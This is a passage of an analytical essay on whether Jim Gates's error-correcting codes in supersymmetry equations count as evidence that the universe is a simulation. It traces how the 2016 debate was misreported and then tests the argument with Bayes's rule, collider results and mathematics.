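On 5 April 2016 the American Museum of Natural History held a debate on whether the universe is a simulation, again with Tyson as moderator. According to the museum's transcript, *2016 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2016), Tyson introduced Gates as someone whose research had forced him to consider "the likelihood that somebody programmed us". Gates immediately replied that he wasn't sure anybody had. The codes had only convinced him that he could no longer call people like Max Tegmark crazy. Tegmark, a cosmologist on the panel, suspects that the universe is entirely mathematical.

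Later Gates said that members of the public often look at his work and tell him he must believe in simulations, and that he answers "no, actually I don't". He said that apart from his own equations, the only place in nature where he had found scientists discussing error-correcting codes was in genetics and evolution, where nobody concludes that life is a programmed simulation. He agreed with Lisa Randall, a physicist on the panel, that any universe needs feedback mechanisms to keep its structures going. When Tyson asked the panellists how likely it is that we live in a simulation, Gates said one percent.

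Another panellist, the physicist Zohreh Davoudi, had proposed looking for signs in cosmic rays that spacetime is a grid of separate points. Gates said such evidence would convince him, whereas he called his own work a mathematical model of physics. If nature turns out not to be supersymmetric, he said, all he has done is "an interesting mathematical fairytale". But he also described the codes as a very specific kind of digital data that seemed "extraordinarily unlikely".

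Two press reports of the evening left out the denial. In Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Clara Moskowitz quoted Gates's remarks about browsers and Tegmark among the reasons to think we might be living in a simulation. She gave Randall's estimate of the odds, "effectively zero", but not Gates's one percent. She also attributed to Gates the idea that a simulation would make resurrection possible, because someone could run the program again. In the transcript, Gates introduces this idea as a non-physicist's response to his work, although he then explains the reasoning himself.

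Lewin's Space.com report, *Is the Universe a Simulation?*, did include the one percent figure. But she wrote that Gates considered such codes "extremely unlikely" in a universe that isn't computed. In the transcript, he calls the codes unlikely but doesn't compare computed and uncomputed universes. Adding that comparison turns his surprise into an argument for a simulation.

Two months later, Kaufman (2016) gave the best short description of Gates's attitude, writing in *The Universe According to Jim Gates* that the discovery had led him to speculate about a simulation "in a mostly joking way".

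### What the retellings changed

In an early retelling, the blog post *Is the Universe a Computer?*, Nova Spivack announced "New Evidence" and quoted the boldest sentences of the 2010 article without Wigner's warning. But he also asked the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram for an opinion. Wolfram compared the idea to seeing a Fibonacci sequence, which began as a puzzle about breeding rabbits, and deciding that rabbits must be behind it. He wrote that the mathematical structure of error-correcting codes also turns up in the packing of spheres, and that "You don't have to use them to correct errors." Spivack himself doubted that the universe is a computer. The forum thread about the video clip repeats much of his description almost word for word but omits Wolfram's reply.

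The most common change is to turn a mathematical code into a computer program. The blog post *Has James Gates Discovered Computer Code in String Theory Equations?* (2012) describes the codes as "the same as what make web browsers work" and includes a welcome to the Matrix. A program is a list of instructions, whereas a code such as {0000, 1111} is a list of permitted strings, which a computer can't run. Gates is responsible for much of this confusion because he called the codes "computer code" and defended the phrase when Tyson questioned it.

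Gates is less responsible for the "fabric" wording. *God and the Simulation Theory* (2020), a religious blog post, credits him with claiming to have found computer code "written in the fabric of the cosmos", which was Tyson's phrase. *Error correcting codes in the fabric of reality* (2025), a forum post by Magical Realist, presents the codes as one of two discoveries that support the idea of a simulation. But the theorem is about the equations of a symmetry that no experiment has found, and Doran and colleagues proved it without observing anything in nature. Gates also went from the mathematics to a claim about nature in 2010, with the phrase "the essence of reality", but he presented it as a conjecture.

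Some readers have gone further and taken the codes as a sign of a designer. Spivack asked whether they might be artifacts of intelligent design, and *God and the Simulation Theory* asks whether God is a "Super-Intelligent Programmer". In the On Being interview, Gates described a blogger who had read his article and wondered how information theory got into the equations of physics. Gates called this a stunning suggestion, but said that physicists probably wouldn't study it. For adinkras, the answer is that the codes follow from the algebra of supersymmetry, so nobody has to put them there separately.

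Automated retellings now repeat the story too. The Experience Machine's *The Matrix Equation*, a podcast episode with an AI-generated conversation, asks whether the codes are the "first tantalizing clues" that we live in a simulation. Summify's one-line profile, *James Gates*, describes the codes as "leading him to believe in simulations", but Gates told the 2016 audience that he didn't hold that belief.

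## Whether the codes are evidence of a simulation

Gates never turned his suggestion into a formal argument, and he doesn't believe its conclusion. Made as strong as possible, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. Doubly-even codes control the structure of supersymmetry equations.
2. Supersymmetry describes our universe, so the codes are part of its laws.
3. Codes like these are so rare in physics that their presence can't be a coincidence.
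4. Such codes exist to protect data from errors, so the universe is probably processing data.
5. A universe that processes data is probably a simulation that someone created.

For the argument to work, the codes only need to make a simulation more likely than it seemed before, not certain. Premise 1 is true of adinkras, at least when time is the only dimension, but it isn't obvious that a mathematical fact can be evidence for a simulation at all.

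### A theorem holds in every universe

The codes follow from the algebra of supersymmetry, so a mathematician could derive them even in a universe that was not a simulation and had no supersymmetry.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the problem precise. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that we live in a simulation and $E$ the evidence:

$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E \mid S)\,P(S) + P(E \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

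$P(S)$ is the prior, the probability someone gives to a simulation before seeing the evidence. $P(E \mid S)$ is the probability of the evidence if we are simulated, and $P(E \mid \text{not } S)$ is its probability if we aren't. Take a prior of 10% and let $E$ be the theorem about codes. The theorem is true either way, so both probabilities are 1:

$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{1 \times 0.1}{1 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9} = 0.1$$

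An estimate of 10% for the probability that we live in a simulation is still 10% after taking the codes into account. Gates's own estimate of 1% and the 17% that Max Tegmark gave at the 2016 debate would also stay the same.

The theorem astonished the people who found it, but their surprise shows how little anyone knew about the algebra and isn't evidence of a simulation. Suppose they would have given the theorem only a 5% chance of being true beforehand. They had no reason to think it likelier in a simulated universe than in an unsimulated one, so 5% goes into both places in the formula and cancels out.

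In the American Museum of Natural History's transcript, David Chalmers, the philosopher on the panel, imagined physicists finding a message in the digits of a constant of nature, telling them that they had guessed right and were in a simulation. That would be strong evidence, because the constant could have had a different value and the message is far likelier if someone put it there. The codes in adinkras are not evidence of this kind, because even a simulator could not have made them different.

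### Whether nature is supersymmetric

A better version of the argument uses supersymmetry in nature, rather than the theorem, as evidence. A simulator can't choose which theorems are true but might be able to choose the laws of physics. If supersymmetry had a 40% chance of occurring in a simulated universe and a 20% chance in an unsimulated one, discovering it would raise a 10% prior probability that we live in a simulation to about 18%. Discovering that nature is not supersymmetric would lower the same 10% to just under 8%.

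Searches for supersymmetric particles have found none so far. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states*, examined proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider that produced two oppositely charged electrons or muons along with missing momentum, a pattern that a pair of supersymmetric particles could leave. It found no excess over the prediction of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, which does not include supersymmetry. In simplified models, this result rules out supersymmetric partners of the electron and muon with masses up to 700 GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV).

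Limits on the partners of quarks and gluons, the particles inside a proton, are often higher. *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025) rules out partners of the gluon with masses up to 2,350 GeV in representative models. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (2026) summarises analyses from ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector at the LHC, and also reports no significant excess. In *Search for direct pair production of top squarks in pp collisions* (2026), which includes data from the collider's latest run, the largest fluctuations were below two standard deviations, small enough to be chance. CERN shut the collider down in June 2026 for an upgrade and plans to switch on the new version in 2030, according to Conover's *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation* (2026).

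These results don't rule out supersymmetry. Lisa Randall pointed out at the debate that the symmetry could be broken at energies too high for any experiment to reach, which would make the partner particles too heavy to find. Premise 2 could therefore still be true, but the argument depends on it being an observed fact.

It is also unclear why a simulator would favour supersymmetry. The best reason I can find in the physics comes from Doran and colleagues, who wrote in 2008 that supersymmetry is the only known systematic way to stabilise the vacuum, the lowest-energy state of a quantum theory. A simulator might want a stable vacuum, but observers in an unsimulated universe would also need one to survive for long.

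A simulator would also have reasons to avoid supersymmetry. It adds a partner for every particle, which means more to compute. It also fits badly on a grid, the usual way to represent space and time in a computer. Applying a supersymmetry operation twice gives a rate of change in time, which involves arbitrarily small time steps, but a grid has a smallest step. Physicists who simulate supersymmetric theories on grids struggle to preserve even part of the symmetry. So a factor of two in favour of supersymmetry is generous, and the true factor could well be less than one.

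### Other places where the codes occur

Since the 1980s, string theory has had a link between codes and physics much like the one in adinkras, although Gates wrote in Physics World that he knew of no comparable link.

Doran and colleagues describe a recipe called Construction A for turning a code into a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in space. For the extended Hamming code, the recipe starts with the points in eight-dimensional space whose coordinates are all whole numbers. Each point gives a string, with 0 for every even coordinate and 1 for every odd one, and the recipe keeps only the points whose strings are codewords. These points form the E₈ lattice, which gives the densest packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions.

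The code's 14 words of weight four each give 16 of the points closest to the origin, because each of the four odd coordinates can be +1 or −1. The other 16 closest points have a single coordinate of +2 or −2 and zeros elsewhere. Together, these 14 × 16 + 16 = 240 points are the roots of E₈, one of the exceptional Lie algebras that mathematicians use to describe continuous symmetries.

Doubly-even weights in the code make every lattice point's squared distance from the origin a multiple of four, or an even number after the lattice is shrunk by a factor of √2. A self-dual code also gives a self-dual lattice. The heterotic string, a version of string theory that David Gross, Jeffrey Harvey, Emil Martinec and Ryan Rohm introduced in 1985, needs a 16-dimensional lattice with these two properties. Only two such lattices exist, and Construction A produces them from the two largest types of 16-bit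 doubly-even code. The same two codes fold a 16-colour adinkra as far as possible.

Gates's group knew about part of this connection. The group wrote in a 2008 paper that the two codes "rather famously" correspond to the Lie algebras E₈×E₈ and D₁₆, which are the symmetries of the two heterotic strings. Gates's statement is still defensible in a narrow sense, since string theorists usually start from the lattices and don't need to mention codes. But the statement doesn't support premise 3, which requires the codes to be rare.

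The link between codes and supersymmetry also has a known explanation. The anticommuting matrices that turn a code into an adinkra generate a Clifford algebra, a structure from the 1870s that physicists also use to describe the spin of fermions. Clifford algebras over the real numbers repeat in a cycle of eight, in which adding eight generators gives the smallest matrices 16 times as many rows and columns. The smallest adinkras likewise have 16 times as many dots for every eight extra colours. *Eigenvalues and Critical Groups of Adinkras* (2022) notes that formulas for counting doubly-even codes depend on the remainder when $N$ is divided by eight.

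Philip Gibbs listed several of these connections on a physics forum, in reply to Umer's (2013) question *Is this pseudo science or real*. Gibbs found it unremarkable that such codes come up in string theory and saw no sign that anyone had programmed them in.

Wigner's warning applies here. In the example Gates borrowed, populations have nothing to do with circles, but π appears in their statistics because the bell curve's formula contains it, and the usual way of calculating the area under that curve involves summing over circles. The codes likewise appear in supersymmetry because of the arithmetic of plus and minus signs, which has nothing to do with sending data. Premise 3 allows only coincidence or purpose as explanations and leaves out shared mathematics.

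The patterns in adinkras match error-correcting codes exactly, as the theorem and its converse show. Some critics understate this. The blogger who writes as Physicist on the website Ask a Mathematician, for example, describes the codes as a pattern that only resembles one from error correction, and thinks Gates went a long way to find a match.

Gates's article also contains a good reply to Wigner, an example of a mathematical pattern revealing something hidden in nature. Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig noticed patterns in diagrams of nuclear particles and correctly inferred that those particles were made of quarks. But the dots in their diagrams stood for particles whose properties physicists had measured, and the quark idea led to predictions that experiments could check. The dots in an adinkra stand for fields in a theory, and Gates offers no prediction based on the codes.

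### Codes that correct nothing

Engineers add codes to data because data gets damaged, so codes in the laws of physics might suggest that the universe has data to protect. At the debate, Randall gave an answer that applies even if the codes do correct errors. Nothing is perfect, she argued, so every universe will have mistakes, and one in which they spread unchecked won't survive. Any lasting universe must therefore have error correction, "simulated or non-simulated". If she is right, finding error correction is about equally likely in both cases, so Bayes's rule again leaves the prior probability of a simulation unchanged.

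Her claim is probably too broad. An electron lasts without any repair mechanism, because it has no lighter charged particle to decay into. Her argument also can't explain the codes in adinkras, which don't correct anything. Gates's comparison with genetics fails for the same reason. Enzymes in a cell repair damaged DNA, often using the intact strand as a template.

Gates took the comparison further in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2017). He said evolution explains error correction in genetics because it gives organisms an advantage. He wondered whether the laws of physics had gone through something similar in an "inchoate epoch" at the beginning of the universe, and he hoped to have an answer within ten years. The codes follow from the algebra, so they need neither evolving laws nor the rival explanation, a programmer. Evolution could at most explain why the universe has supersymmetric laws, if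 it does.

Even if a simulator's computer needed error correction, the codes would more naturally be in the computer's memory than in the physics of the simulated world. Tegmark made the related point that the video-game character Super Mario might work out all the rules of his world and still not know whether it was running on a Mac or a Windows machine.

Holographic theories, in which a space with gravity is equivalent to a quantum system without gravity on its boundary, do contain codes that protect information. Ahmed Almheiri, Xi Dong and Daniel Harlow argued in *Bulk Locality and Quantum Error Correction in AdS/CFT*, a 2014 preprint, that the boundary stores information about the interior redundantly, so that one can recover it even after losing part of the boundary. Fernando Pastawski, Beni Yoshida, Harlow and John Preskill built explicit models of such codes in 2015. Quanta Magazine's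 *Entanglement Builds Space-Time. Now “Magic” Gives It Gravity* (2026) describes recent work on how gravity might arise in these theories. But these are quantum codes and come from a different argument than the codes in adinkras. The best-understood examples also have a negatively curved spacetime, unlike our universe. Error correction is a serious subject in physics because of this work, and explaining it does not require assuming that someone programmed the universe.

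### Computation without a creator

At the debate, Chalmers distinguished the computational universe hypothesis, that the universe is fundamentally a computation, from the simulation hypothesis, which adds that someone created the computation for a purpose. He said evidence for the first is "completely neutral" on whether there is a simulator.

Bayes's rule gives a slightly different answer. Suppose someone assigns 10% to a computation with a creator, 30% to a computation without one and 60% to a universe that isn't a computation. Proof that the universe is a computation would raise the first figure to 25% and the second to 75%. The proof would make a simulation more likely only by ruling out the third possibility. A computation without a creator would still be three times as likely as one with a creator, so supporting premise 5 would require some reason to reverse those odds.

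The philosopher of science Papayannopoulos (2016) further separates the idea that the universe is a simulation from the idea that it is computational. A simulation needs a computer in some deeper reality, but a computational universe doesn't have to run on anything else. Something can compute without simulating anything, as a pocket calculator does.

The codes aren't good evidence of computation either. One popular model of a computational universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change in discrete time steps according to the states of their neighbours. A doubly-even code has no time steps and no rule for changing anything. The supersymmetry equations associated with it treat time as continuous, whereas one would expect a digital computer to run in discrete steps.

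Tyson suggested another reason the codes seem to point to computers. In an age of information technology, he said, people may find computing solutions to their problems the way a hammer finds nails, and the codes might be "the fad of the moment". Gates replied that his work would become physics only if an experiment found supersymmetry. That doesn't answer Tyson, who was asking whether the codes were really there or Gates had forced them onto the problem.

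Gates could have given a better answer from his group's 2008 paper, which describes the same structure with polygons before it introduces codes. The polygons are drawn on $N$ points, one for each supersymmetry operation. Each has a number of corners divisible by four, and they are chosen so that any two share an even number of corners. These polygons contain the same information as the codewords. So the structure is not a fad, and people could have found it long before computers. But Tyson is right about the interpretation, because probably nobody would have thought of the Matrix if the group had used only polygons.

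### Arguments that don't use the codes

Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage proposed a test of whether we live in a simulation in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012). Physicists who simulate the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, replace continuous spacetime with a finite grid because no computer can handle infinitely many points. Beane, Davoudi and Savage assumed that anyone simulating our universe would also have limited resources and use a grid.

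A grid would change the relation between a particle's energy and its momentum, most of all at very high energies. Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles anyone has observed, so they are useful for testing this. A grid also has preferred directions, which could affect the directions the highest-energy rays arrive from.

The test depends on the simulator using methods like ours, and it would not detect a fine enough grid. Papayannopoulos adds that other hypotheses might explain the same data. Chalmers's objection also applies, since a grid could exist without a creator. But unlike the codes, an uneven pattern of cosmic rays would be more likely if spacetime were a grid than if it were continuous. It would therefore be real evidence, of the kind Gates said would convince him. Davoudi said at the debate that no such evidence existed yet.

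The best-known argument that we live in a simulation does not rely on evidence from physics such as Gates's codes. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate minds like ours, almost none of those that can do so choose to run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. He reasoned that if simulated minds vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, any particular mind is probably simulated.

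Randall objected that Bostrom's argument doesn't have well-defined probabilities, and she saw no reason why advanced beings would want to simulate us. Tegmark objected that the argument relies on what computers can do under the laws of physics we observe, while a simulator's universe might have different laws. Neither objection involves codes. Bostrom published the argument five years before the theorem about adinkras, and it would be just as strong or weak if supersymmetry had no codes in it.
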